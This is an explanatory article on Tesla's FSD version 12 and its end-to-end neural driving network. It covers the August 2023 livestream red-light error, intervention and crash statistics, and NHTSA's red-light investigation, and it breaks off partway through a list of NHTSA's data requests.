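# Tesla FSD v12: the move to end-to-end neural driving, the 2023 red-light livestream and the question of verification

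## How version 12 replaced written driving rules with a trained network

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance software for its electric cars. It uses the car's cameras to steer, accelerate and brake along a route the driver has chosen, on both city streets and highways. Tesla first released it to customers as "FSD (Beta)" and later renamed it "FSD (Supervised)", the name used in *TSLA Q1 2024 Update* (2024). The newer name is more accurate, because in customers' cars FSD is a Level 2 system on the scale published by the engineering body SAE International, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the human supervises and stays responsible. When version 12 arrived, Fortune (2024) reported that the cars still could not drive themselves and that Tesla told owners to be ready to intervene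 at all times.

An intervention is a moment when the human driver takes over from the software, usually by braking or turning the wheel. Tesla and outside observers both use the distance between interventions as a rough score for the software. The score is rough because it also depends on the driver, and a nervous driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one in the same car.

Version 12, which the first customers outside Tesla received in January 2024, uses a neural network to make driving decisions. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which engineers set by training it on examples instead of writing instructions. Earlier versions used neural networks mainly to perceive the car's surroundings, and their decisions came largely from instructions that engineers had written in the programming language C++.

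### One red light, two designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, and a traffic light 40 metres ahead is red.

Version 11 was a modular stack, a driving system built from separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, joined by interfaces that engineers define. Images from eight cameras went first to the perception networks. Torque News, covering Tesla's 2021 AI Day for engineers, reported that these networks detected objects, read traffic lights and predicted lanes. Their results went into a three-dimensional model of the scene, which Tesla called the vector space. AIwire (2023) described much the same arrangement in March 2023, with the networks still detecting traffic lights. An engineer could therefore look up "red light, 40 metres ahead" in the system's data.

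The planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path and speed, worked from that model. Ashok Elluswamy, who then led Tesla's planning team and now leads its AI work, explained how at the 2021 event, which CEO Interviews has transcribed. The planner simulated thousands of possible manoeuvres with simple physics and scored them on safety, comfort and progress towards the destination. It then smoothed the best one into a final path by adjusting it to reduce explicit penalties for factors such as closeness to obstacles, travel time and sideways jerk. 42HOW's *2022 AI Day* (2022), an account of the following year's event, adds traffic lights and regulations to these factors and says the planner had 50 milliseconds to make a decision. In our example, the planner would reject a path that crosses the stop line and accept one that brakes at about 2.8 metres per second squared, just enough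 to stop within 40 metres. The control software would then turn that path into pressure on the brakes.

By 2022 this planner was a hybrid in which written code organised the search and applied the constraints, so calling it "rules" simplifies it somewhat. According to 42HOW, it already contained a small network, trained partly on human driving, that could propose a path in a tenth of a millisecond, compared with one to five milliseconds for the physics-based method. Another part of the scoring rated how closely a path resembled what a human would do. This appears to conflict with Elon Musk's statement on Tesla's January 2024 earnings call, as transcribed by Rev (2024), that version 12 was the first use of AI for path planning and vehicle control as well as for perception.

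In version 12, a network takes in camera video and outputs driving commands. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at a computer-vision workshop, described a single large network that takes in pixels and other sensor data and produces the car's next action. He said it "no longer is doing explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries as an intermediate step. A red light enters the network as a patch of bright pixels in a series of images. Those pixels change the values in successive layers of the network, which then outputs a negative acceleration. The network learned this response from training video that showed drivers braking for many red lights, not from a rule an engineer wrote.

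Engineers therefore correct mistakes differently in version 12. If a version 11 car ran a red light, an engineer could check whether the perception networks had missed the light, the software had matched it to the wrong lane, or the planner had given it the wrong weight, and then fix that part. With version 12, engineers mainly change the training examples or the training objective, retrain the network, and test whether it behaves better.

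### Learning to drive by imitation

Imitation learning means training a network to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Each training example has two halves. One is the state, *s*: the last few seconds of video, the car's speed, the planned route. The other is the action, *a*, that the human took in that state, such as a steering angle and a rate of braking. Write π(*s*) for the action that the network outputs when given state *s*. In its simplest textbook form, training looks for the weights that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible over *N* examples:

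L = (1/N) Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

The loss is the average squared difference between what the network would have done and what the person did. At our red light the human brakes at 2.8 metres per second squared. A half-trained network might brake at only 0.5. The difference of 2.3 is squared, and the result, about 5.3, goes into the loss. The training program then calculates the gradients, which are how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process over millions of examples.

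The formula has no term for traffic law or collisions. Braking too weakly by 2.3 adds the same amount to the loss on an empty road as in front of a red light. Engineers can choose to correct for this by giving some examples more weight or by adding other objectives. Tesla has not published the loss it uses, and its training may no longer be pure imitation. In the same talk, Elluswamy mentioned reinforcement learning as one use for the company's simulator. In reinforcement learning, a network improves by trying actions and receiving a score for the results.

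A network can also match the human driver for the wrong reason. When a light turns green, the neighbouring cars usually start to move as well, so a network that responded to the cars instead of the light would score well on most clips. The amount of input leaves a lot of room for such errors. In the post he published alongside the talk, which Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces in translation, Elluswamy assumed seven cameras, 36 images a second, five million pixels per image and 30 seconds of history, cut into patches of five pixels by five. That makes about 1.5 billion patches. With maps, sound and motion data, he put the total at roughly two billion pieces of input, from which the network must produce two numbers, the next steering and acceleration commands. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at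 Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) gave the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Tesla tries to prevent such errors by training on a large and varied set of data, since a false cue that works in one set of scenes should fail in others.

Researchers knew of two more weaknesses long before version 12. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains that the network needs the route as an input, because the same view of a junction calls for different actions depending on whether the car is to turn or go straight on. The survey also describes how small errors build up. A car that drifts from the path a human would have taken reaches situations that are rare in the recordings, where its next action is likely to be worse. One remedy is to add artificial examples of a car recovering from such drift.

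### Isaacson's account of the project

Most of what outsiders know about the origins of version 12 comes from Walter Isaacson, who followed Musk for his biography *Elon Musk* (2023). In a section titled *Cars that learn from humans*, he describes a meeting on 2 December 2022 between Musk and Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on Tesla's Autopilot team. Musk was thinking of moving Shroff to Twitter, which Musk had just bought. Shroff wanted to stay, and pitched his project, a "neural network path planner", as "like ChatGPT, but for cars". It would imitate how people had handled complex situations.

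At that point the network was meant to supplement the rules. In Isaacson's account, Shroff described choosing the car's path by "also relying on" a network. When an intervention kept recurring in early 2023, the team worked on both the rules and the network to fix it. Musk had made miles per intervention the measure of progress, so the engineers displayed it on 85-inch screens, and they struck a gong when they solved a problem. By mid-April, when Musk rode through Palo Alto for 25 minutes in a test car, the software had only a "bare minimum" of traditional code. He never touched the wheel, but he pressed the accelerator a couple of times when he thought the car was too timid. Shroff told him the new software ran ten times faster and could eventually allow Tesla to delete 300,000 lines of code. Musk then told the team to move resources to the project, which many of them had doubted.

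After the drive, the team discussed how much data the method needed. The network had not worked well until it had trained on at least a million video clips, and it became really good after a million and a half. Musk saw the need for so much data as a commercial advantage for Tesla, which had almost two million cars on the road that could supply video. The claim is loose, because Isaacson does not say how the engineers measured "well", and a threshold found for one network in the spring of 2023 might not hold for a larger one.

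Sources also disagree about whether the network had analysed 10 million clips or 10 million frames by early 2023. Teslarati, reporting on a preview of Isaacson's book, wrote "video clips". The book has "frames", as does the long passage quoted by the blogger Greenspun (2023). A frame is a single image, while a clip lasts 45 seconds to a minute, according to Elluswamy at the 2021 AI Day. At 36 images a second, even a 45-second clip holds 1,620 frames from each camera, so 10 million frames would make only about 6,200 single-camera clips. That is hard to reconcile with a network that needed a million clips to work at all. Either Tesla took only a few frames from each clip or Isaacson should have written "clips", which fits the rest of his account better.

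### Copying good drivers, and their habits

Shroff told Isaacson that Tesla used only video of people who had handled a situation well. Imitating every driver would produce an average driver. Human labelers, many in Buffalo, New York, watched and graded the recordings. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

This selection shapes how the trained network drives, as written rules used to. A five-star ride is smooth and considerate, but not necessarily lawful in every detail. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Tesla Build a ChatGPT for Vehicles?* gives the best-known example, which is that more than 95% of drivers roll slowly through stop signs instead of stopping completely. If that figure is right, fewer than one recording in twenty shows a full stop, and a labeler looking for smooth driving has little reason to mark down the rest. A network that minimises the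 loss on such clips will also roll through. The magazine reported that the head of the federal road-safety regulator, presumably the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was looking into whether self-driving cars might be allowed to do the same.

Tesla could correct the rolling-stop habit by keeping only clips with full stops, penalising rolling stops during training, or adding a written rule after the network. Each fix requires an engineer to notice the habit first and decide that the car should follow the law instead of copying the drivers. Red lights are easier because nearly all drivers stop for them, so the recordings mostly agree with the law. However, many US drivers turn right on red, which is often legal after a stop, and the network has to learn from examples alone when a car may move past a red signal.

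The network's ability to break a driving rule was also part of its appeal. In the demonstration that persuaded Musk, a car steered around trash cans, fallen cones and debris, crossing lane lines where it had to.

### What Tesla means by "end-to-end"

Tesla announced the change to customers in one sentence of its January 2024 release notes, which Drive Tesla Canada (2024) reproduced. Tesla wrote that driving on city streets now relied on "a single end-to-end neural network", which had learned from millions of clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++. Musk said 330,000 lines on the earnings call that month.

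The wording is narrower than much of the coverage. It covers only city streets, and Fortune (2025) reported that highway driving kept its hand-written commands until the end of September 2024. It also gives the amount of code Tesla removed but not the amount that remained. Tesla used a weaker verb in a text for shareholders the same month, writing that the system uses AI "to influence vehicle controls" (Shacknews, *Tesla (TSLA) Q4 2023 earnings results and conference call transcript*).

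In its narrow sense, "end-to-end" driving means that a single network turns camera images directly into controls. ALVINN, a neural network from 1989, already mapped images of the road to steering commands. In 2016 Nvidia trained a more modern network, later known as PilotNet, on human driving, and it steered a car on real roads.

In the wider sense, "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system. The system can keep separate parts for detecting objects, mapping the road and predicting traffic, as long as engineers train all the parts together and use errors in the final driving plan to adjust each one. Guan and colleagues treat UniAD, a research system from 2023, as the turning point for this approach. It has distinct parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, all organised around the plan, and researchers can read each part's output. In Understanding AI's *Waymo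 and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Google's sister company and Tesla's main rival in driverless taxis, also says the term refers to training and doesn't specify an architecture. Waymo's software has three large modules, and error signals from the last one flow back into the other two.

Tesla's statements support the narrow meaning, although Elluswamy says engineers can prompt the same network to output other things as well, such as traffic lights, road boundaries or an explanation in words. He calls these outputs auxiliary and says only the control actions matter in the car. In the modular stack, the planner received "red light" as an input and acted on it. An auxiliary output of "red light" is weaker evidence of what the car acted on, because the network could produce it correctly while the braking command depended on something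 else. By June 2026, Elluswamy was describing these outputs as something like reasoning traces that help produce the right action, which would tie them more closely to the control actions. He did not explain how closely they are tied in the software customers use.

Neither the release note nor the 2025 talk gives the network's size, the loss, or the share of training that is imitation. The Understanding AI writer suspects that Tesla plays down how modular its system is because investors like the simpler story, but he offers no inside evidence. Tesla also hasn't explained whether any hand-written rules still check the network's output before the car acts on it. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes one such check. Woven's planner is a trained network, but a small layer of rules guarantees that the car stops a minimum distance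 from a red light, even if the network would have stopped closer.

### Why Tesla gave up the modular design

Elluswamy said in 2025 that Tesla had used the old approach "because it was so much easier to debug". When a system has separate parts, engineers can test each one against its own standard and trace a failure to its source. If such a system made an error like the one in Musk's August 2023 livestream, when he had to stop the car from entering an intersection against a red light, they could check what the perception networks had output and how the planner had used it.

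His first reason for giving this up is that human values are hard to write as code. He showed a car on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. Crossing into the oncoming lane is normally a bad idea, but it was sensible here because the view was clear and nobody was coming. To program that choice, an engineer would have to decide how bad it is to drive through a puddle and how bad it is to enter the oncoming lane, for every combination of visibility and traffic. Braking is a milder case of the same problem, because how early a passenger wants the car to slow down depends on the speed and the situation. A network can learn these preferences from how people drove.

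The second reason is that information is lost between modules. A perception module has to reduce the scene to categories its designers thought of in advance, and the planner doesn't receive whatever doesn't fit. In Elluswamy's example, the car waited for a flock of chickens that were waiting to cross a road, but backed up and drove around some geese that were just standing on one. A list of detected objects might have "bird" in both cases. In the post that Wallstreetcn translated, he wrote that gradients in a network trained as a whole can run from the controls back to the sensor inputs, so a driving mistake can change how the system processes the image. He added that a single network takes a predictable time to run, which is useful in a moving car. In 2026 he argued that modular systems have limited potential, however good they look on paper.

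These reasons do not all support the same design. The argument about values supports a trained planner, but Woven's trained planner still receives its picture of the world from a separate perception system. The argument about gradients supports joint training, which UniAD and Waymo combine with readable modules. Only the point about running time and Tesla's bet that simple designs gain most from more data favour a single network as such. The puddle example is persuasive, but it applies poorly to traffic lights, because stopping at a red light involves hardly any weighing of values and was among the easiest rules in the old code to write down.

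## What the August 2023 livestream showed

The public first saw version 12 in action on the evening of Friday 25 August 2023, when Musk broadcast about 45 minutes of driving around Palo Alto, California, on X, the social network he owns. He had to take over once, at a red light.

Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, describes a sunny day, rush-hour traffic and a pixelated picture. Musk sat in the driver's seat of his own Model S, filming on a handheld phone, and Elluswamy sat beside him. According to Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X* (2023), the car had the Hardware 3 computer, although Tesla already had the faster Hardware 4. The software was an internal build. Tesla's beta testers, customers who tried new versions early, were still getting version 11.4.7.

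### What Musk said and what the car did

Musk spent much of the drive listing things that nobody had programmed. EV A2Z quoted him as saying, "There's no line of code that says slow down for speed bumps." He said the same about giving cyclists room, stopping at stop signs and waiting for other cars.

A video can't confirm claims like these, because a car with a written rule for speed bumps would also slow down for them. It can show how well the car drove, which was well for most of the 45 minutes. The car steered smoothly through a construction zone with dozens of cones. About two minutes in, Tesla Oracle noted, it stopped correctly at a red light and then made an unprotected left turn, in which a car has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic. It slowed for several speed bumps at around five minutes. At one roundabout it waited for two approaching cars to pass, and Electrek, a news site about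 electric vehicles, thought it handled roundabouts better than earlier versions had. When it reached its first destination, it parked itself by the kerb, according to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*.

The car also made at least two mistakes without Musk intervening. At about 1:45, just after the construction zone, it drove into the wrong lane and soon corrected itself. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk's Tesla 'FSD' V12 Demonstration Shows More 'FSD' Flaws* called Musk lucky that there was no oncoming traffic. Kothari reported that the car also slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping.

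During the drive, Musk said that barely 5% of drivers come to a complete stop at stop signs, and Elluswamy corrected the figure to 0.5%. At that rate, a million recordings of stop signs would contain only about 5,000 full stops. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted, which presumably means that engineers gave full stops much more weight in training than they have on real roads. That training was not enough at this sign. Regulators had already pressed Tesla in February 2023 to recall nearly 363,000 cars with the older FSD Beta, partly because it could act unsafely around intersections, as Fortune (2023) reported.

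### The error at the red light

404 Media's *Elon Musk Shows Self-Driving Tesla Accelerating Into Oncoming Traffic* describes the error most clearly and places it at 19 minutes and 50 seconds, a few seconds earlier than Tesla Oracle and Electrek do. Musk's car was waiting at a red light in the lane for going straight. The junction had one signal for the left-turn lane and another for cars going straight or turning right. When the left-turn signal changed to a green arrow, Musk's car lurched forward, although the other signal was still red.

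At many large American intersections, opposing left-turn lanes get green arrows at the same time, so oncoming cars turn across the path of anyone going straight. 404 Media describes oncoming cars turning in front of Musk. The danger was therefore a collision with turning traffic, at low speed because his car had only just started moving.

Musk said, "This is our first intervention because the car should be going straight." He added that errors like this were why Tesla had not released the software. 404 Media reported hearing him slam on the brakes, while Business Insider's *Elon Musk's Tesla almost ran a red light during a FSD demo* (2023) reported that he appeared to grab the steering wheel.

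Electrek also reported that the passenger said "this version had a slight regression with traffic lights", meaning that it handled them slightly worse than an earlier version. If the remark was accurate, Tesla already knew about the problem. Retraining can cause such regressions because many behaviours share the same weights, so a change that improves one can make another worse.

Musk was also supposed to be supervising the car while he filmed. Holding a phone at the wheel is against California law and, Electrek pointed out, Tesla's own manual. Captain James Reifschneider of the Palo Alto police told The Verge that an officer who saw the phone in the driver's hand could have issued a ticket (quoted in Teslarati's *Elon Musk won’t be issued a ticket over Tesla FSD V12 livestream*). No officer had seen it, and an officer has to be able to testify in court about what they observed. The fine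 would have been $20 for a first offence (Kothari, 2023, *Police Spare Tesla CEO Elon Musk From Fine Over Illegal Livestream*). Musk's quick intervention showed that he was alert, as Teslarati noted, but a car pulling away from a standstill is one of the easier errors to catch.

### Why did the car move?

Electrek thought the car had detected a green light for another lane. Version 11 had an explicit step that matched lights to lanes, but version 12 may not. In that case, the equivalent mistake would be that the network had learned to go when it detects a green light ahead, without fully learning which lane each light controls.

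Business Insider wrote that the software misread the signal. If so, the network was following the correct light but got its state wrong, perhaps by mistaking the green arrow for a round green light. The two are the same colour and differ only in the shape of a small patch of pixels.

The network may also have learned to follow neighbouring cars, with the lights having little influence. Any cars waiting in the left-turn lane would have started to move when their arrow turned green, and the Tesla would have moved with them. Musk's comment that the car "should be going straight" suggests another possibility, that the software was planning to turn left and obeyed the arrow from the wrong lane.

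The video does not show which of these explanations is correct, because under each one the car would have moved when the arrow changed. A simpler explanation, that the car ignored red lights in general, is unlikely because it had stopped at one earlier and was waiting at this one.

To find the cause, engineers would need the car's record of those few seconds: the original camera images, the route and planned path, and any readings of the lights and lanes that the network produced. The planned path would show whether a left turn was planned. A green reading for the straight-ahead light would point to a misread light, while a red reading for that light and a green one for the left turn would point to the wrong lane or a misleading cue. However, the network's readings do not always show what its driving depends on.

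A better test is to replay the scene through the same network, changing one thing at a time. Engineers could black out the arrow and leave the cars moving, then restore the arrow and freeze the cars. If the network still accelerated in the first replay but not in the second, it was responding to the cars. Tesla later described tools that could help with this. Teslarati's coverage of Elluswamy's 2025 talk reported that the company could reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from video in milliseconds and had built a neural simulator. Tesla has not said publicly whether it ran such a test on this junction, and it did not answer Vice's request for comment at the time.

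Without waiting for a diagnosis, Musk said the solution was "essentially to feed the network a bunch more video of traffic lights", according to Vice's *Elon Musk Stops Self-Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection In Demo*. He specified controlled left turns, which have their own green arrow, and said "then it'll work".

Training on more videos is a reasonable idea if they come from drivers waiting to go straight. These drivers stay put when the arrow turns green and the neighbouring cars leave, so many such clips would teach the network that neither the arrow nor the cars are a reason to go. Clips from drivers turning left would not help, because those drivers go when the arrow turns green. More clips might also do little if the problem was that the network could not make out the arrow's shape.

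A shortage of examples may not have been the whole cause. Left-turn arrows are common, so a network trained on more than a million clips had probably seen many. If an earlier build handled lights better, the latest round of training probably made something worse. In a KrASIA article, the technology chief of Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, makes the general point that teams that don't separate one kind of failure from another can keep adding data while learning little about what needs fixing. Almost two years after the livestream, Elias Martinez, one of the earliest FSD testers, told Fortune (2025) that he was still seeing FSD run red lights.

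### What one intervention says about the rate

One intervention in 45 minutes sounds like a measurement of how often the software failed, but it is a very imprecise one. The usual way to see this is to treat interventions as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ interventions per 45-minute drive, the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them in one drive is:

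P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

A 95% confidence interval contains the values of λ that are reasonably consistent with seeing one intervention. At the lower end, the probability of seeing at least one is only 2.5%, and solving 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 0.03. At the upper end, the probability of seeing one or fewer is 2.5%, and solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 5.6.

The drive is therefore compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 interventions per 45 minutes, or from one every 30 hours to one every eight minutes. In miles per intervention, Tesla's preferred measure at the time, the range is about 3 to 590 if we assume the car averaged 20 miles per hour. That range includes both software that is exhausting to supervise and software that hardly ever needs the driver to intervene.

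The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Including the wrong lane and the rolled stop sign brings the total to three errors, and the interval becomes 0.6 to 8.8 per drive. The red-light problem is better measured against the number of times the car waited to go straight while a left-turn arrow was green. If this happened three times and the car failed once, the 95% interval for that failure rate would run from about 1% to 91%.

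Even these wide intervals are valid only if the drive was a fair sample of the software's driving, which is doubtful. Musk set off from Tesla's engineering headquarters and said on camera that they had "just dropped a random pin at Stanford", according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Demos Tesla's FSD 12 in Palo Alto Test Drive*, and that the car had never seen the construction zone before. The cones may well have been new, but the surrounding streets were among those Tesla knew best, and Musk had ridden through Palo Alto in a test car that April. Current and former Tesla workers later told Business Insider that the company had optimised its networks for Musk's routes and had examined video from his cars with particular care (Electrek, 2024). If that applied to this drive, the software probably did worse elsewhere.

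Musk broadcast the drive live, so Tesla could not cut out the failure or discard the drive and film another. In 2016, Tesla had released a promotional video of a car supposedly driving itself. Elluswamy later testified that the video was not meant to show accurately what the technology could do (Fortune, 2025). A forum post, *Elon Musk's Sneak Peek at Tesla Full Self-Driving V12, “Nothing But Nets”*, quotes a Reuters report of his testimony that Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park. The 2023 livestream was much more honest evidence, even though Tesla's chief executive chose where to go.

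A longer record would narrow the interval only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 hours, Tesla would need about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 4,000 drives as long as this one. The drives would all have to use the same build, since retraining can change the failure rate, and they would have to cover the places where customers drive. Chaudhari, a researcher quoted in Freethink's *Tesla’s new self-driving software throws out its old code entirely*, doubts that testing can ever cover every situation.

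### How people judged the drive

Dan O'Dowd, a software executive who campaigns for a ban on FSD, posted the clip and called the software defective and dangerous. Musk's supporters replied that he was ignoring 40 minutes of impressive driving, and X users attached a note saying that this version was not available to the public. O'Dowd answered with the joke about asking Mrs Lincoln how she had otherwise liked the play. Robert Scoble, a former technology evangelist at Microsoft, acknowledged the mistake but saw a "paradigm shift" in a machine that had learned to get around by watching videos.

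Scoble and O'Dowd were mostly arguing about different things. Scoble was impressed that the method worked at all, and one drive is decent evidence for that, provided Tesla described the software accurately. A system that had learned nearly everything from examples got through most of a rush-hour trip, including unprotected turns and roundabouts. O'Dowd cared about safety, and the successes are weak evidence of that. A single failure at an ordinary junction in good weather showed that this build needed a human ready to brake, but it did not support his call to ban the versions customers were using, because those ran different software.

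Electrek concluded that version 12 improved the car's control but was nowhere near ready, and said it needed to see much more driving in better video. Musk had said he would do another drive that weekend, but he didn't.

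## The road record since the 2024 release

Tesla kept version 12 inside the company for five months after the livestream. Employees tested it in late 2023, and when it missed an expected holiday release, Musk said it was going through extra testing, Drive Tesla Canada reported. A few customers received version 12.1.2 on 21 January 2024. It still had "Beta" in its name, although Musk had said version 12 would drop the label. Tesla released the software more widely in March 2024 with version 12.3, and renamed it "FSD (Supervised)" that spring.

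Highway driving moved to the end-to-end network last, around the end of September 2024, according to Hetzner's Fortune article *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing* (2025). Tesla made the switch partway through the 12.5 series, so two cars running "12.5" could be using very different software on the highway.

By January 2025 Tesla had moved on to version 13.2, and by September 2026 its employees in China were testing version 14.2. In June 2025 Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). Unsupervised rides followed on 22 January 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time* (2026). On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin.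 The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified them (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that in October the service still covered only a few cities and sometimes used human safety monitors.

The robotaxis are poor evidence about version 12, because Tesla has retrained the network many times since. The best evidence on version 12 comes from a 2024 road test and from owners who logged their drives on the 12.5 builds. Federal investigators examine all versions of FSD, so their totals mix version 12 with older and newer software.

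### How often drivers took over

AMCI Testing, a firm that evaluates cars, drove about 1,600 kilometres (1,000 miles) with version 12 and had to intervene 75 times, or once every 13 miles. The OECD's *Tesla FSD v12 Faces Repeated Safety-Critical Failures and Human Interventions* collects press reports that the car ran red lights and crossed into oncoming traffic. AMCI published its results in late September 2024, just before Tesla switched highway driving to the end-to-end system, so any highway miles in the test ran on the older code.

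Seventy-five interventions are a far better sample than the livestream's single one. The same Poisson method gives a 95% interval of roughly one intervention every 11 to 17 miles, if the interventions were independent. They may not have been, since a car that fails at a junction once may fail there on every pass.

The larger uncertainty is what AMCI's number measures. Testers choose their roads, and those looking for weaknesses may choose harder ones than an owner's commute. They also choose when to take over, and nobody can know what the car would have done if they hadn't. Some of the 75 interventions probably prevented a crash and others only an awkward moment. Running a red light is a failure regardless of the tester's judgment, so the red-light cases are stronger evidence than the total.

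Owners provide a different kind of data through TeslaFSDTracker, a website run by the early FSD tester Elias Martinez. Volunteers log their miles and mark which interventions were critical. Hetzner reported these averages in January 2025:

| Miles per critical intervention | Version 12.5 builds | Version 13.2 |
|---|---|---|
| City streets | 21 | 40 |
| Highways | 85 | 724 |

Only the left-hand column concerns version 12. Musk praised the highway figures as "exponential improvement", but the older average included builds from before the highway switch, so he was comparing a fully trained system with a mixture of hand-written and trained highway driving. Observers who counted only from the switch onwards found a much more gradual improvement. City streets make a fairer comparison because the end-to-end network already handled them throughout the 12.5 series. The distance there slightly less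 than doubled. Some of that gain may have come from hardware, since version 13.2 ran only on cars with the newer Hardware 4 computer.

The volunteers are also self-selected. People who log every drive tend to be enthusiasts, and they learn where the software fails. The OECD's collection includes a CleanTechnica reviewer who used version 12.3.6 for five months in northern Wisconsin and called it fabulous, but still found repeatable safety failures. An owner like that may avoid junctions where the software fails, which raises the score, or may keep returning to see whether Tesla has fixed the problem, which lowers it. Neither the size nor the direction of this bias is known.

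AMCI's figure of 13 miles between interventions is compatible with the volunteers' 21 miles on city streets, because AMCI counted every intervention and the volunteers' figure covers only critical ones. Judging by both figures, a person supervising version 12 in a city in 2024 would probably have had to step in fairly often, perhaps on most days with a long commute. Hetzner compares the volunteers' figures with the 17,311 miles between interventions that Waymo reported for 2023. Differences in counting can't explain the whole gap, but Waymo's cars drove on different roads under different supervisors, so the ratio does not measure relative safety.

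### Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla prefers to publish crash rates. By May 2026, it had reported more than 10 billion miles driven with FSD and one major crash per 5.3 million miles, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese account of the disputes over the software. Tesla considers this rate better than the average human driver's.

Over so many miles, chance has little effect on the measured crash rate. If the rate held over the whole distance, there would have been about 1,900 major crashes, enough to estimate the average to within about 5%. The problems are in the comparison with human drivers.

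Critics cited by Sina object that drivers use FSD mostly on easy roads such as highways, while the figures for human drivers include city streets, night driving and bad weather. As a hypothetical example, suppose people have 0.5 major crashes per million miles on highways and 2 per million in cities, and drive equally far on both. Their average is 1.25 per million miles, or one crash every 800,000 miles. If FSD is as safe as they are on each type of road, but 90% of its miles are on highways, its average is 0.65, or one crash every 1.5 million miles. FSD would look almost twice as safe as human drivers without having prevented any crashes.

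The definition of a "major" crash can also distort the comparison. If one count includes only crashes that set off the airbags and the other includes every crash reported to the police, the first will be lower even for identical driving. A fair comparison needs the same threshold for both counts and cars of similar age, because newer cars have better brakes and automatic emergency braking.

A bigger problem is that a human was supervising. On version 13.2, volunteers reported a critical intervention every 724 miles on highways. At that rate, drivers would make about 7,300 critical interventions for each major crash in Tesla's statistics. Most of those interventions would not have prevented a major crash, and the two figures come from different drivers and partly different versions. Still, Tesla's figure measures how safe the car is with a person ready to brake, not how safe the software would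 be alone, and it would stay good even if the software made many errors that people caught.

The road record also mostly covers later software. Electrek put Tesla's FSD total at over 8 billion miles in February 2026, so roughly a fifth of the distance was added in about three months. Miles from 2024 are probably a small part of the total.

### The red-light investigation

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles, every Tesla equipped with FSD under the "Beta" or "Supervised" name. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Forty-four of the reports were complaints sent to the agency. The rest came from the media and from crash reports that manufacturers must file under NHTSA's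 Standing General Order.

Six of the manufacturer's reports describe a Tesla that approached a red light with FSD engaged, entered the intersection and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely, then driven into the intersection while the light was still red. Another 18 complaints and one media report allege that cars failed to stop fully or stay stopped, or showed the wrong signal colour on the screen.

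Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since taken action there, and Sina describes the action as a software change. The repetition makes a random glitch less likely and suggests that something about the place, such as its signals, lane layout or map data, set off the error. A fix for one intersection would not show that the cars could handle similar ones elsewhere.

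Besides the red-light reports, NHTSA had 22 reports of cars that entered or tried to enter lanes for oncoming traffic, and 11 of cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane for going straight. Some reports appear in more than one group.

The crashes that followed a complete stop resemble the livestream error, which also began from a standstill, but the resemblance does not show that they had the same cause. NHTSA has not said whether a neighbouring signal turned green before these cars moved, and its opening document does not give their software versions. Sina writes that investigators took the full stops as a sign that the cars saw the light but made a bad decision. NHTSA did not draw that conclusion in the document, and it would not follow from a stop alone, because a car can read a red light correctly, stop for it, and misread it seconds later.

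NHTSA's main concern is whether a driver can supervise this kind of behaviour. A driver who sees the car stop properly has good reason to relax, and then has perhaps a second or two to intervene when it moves. The agency is therefore examining what warnings drivers received and how much time they had to react.

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. The total of 80 was 38% higher than in October, though publicity about the investigation may have encouraged people to complain. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), also added violations at railway crossings to the alleged defect. Sina reports that in June 2025 a Tesla using FSD drove onto railway tracks in Pennsylvania. The people inside got out, and a freight train hit the car minutes later.

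The letter asks for much of what outsiders would need to explain the livestream error. For every crash, NHTSA wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with:

- how the system classified each signal and lane marking, whether it was right, and whether it conflicted with the map
- the movement and lane the system planned, and what it showed the driver
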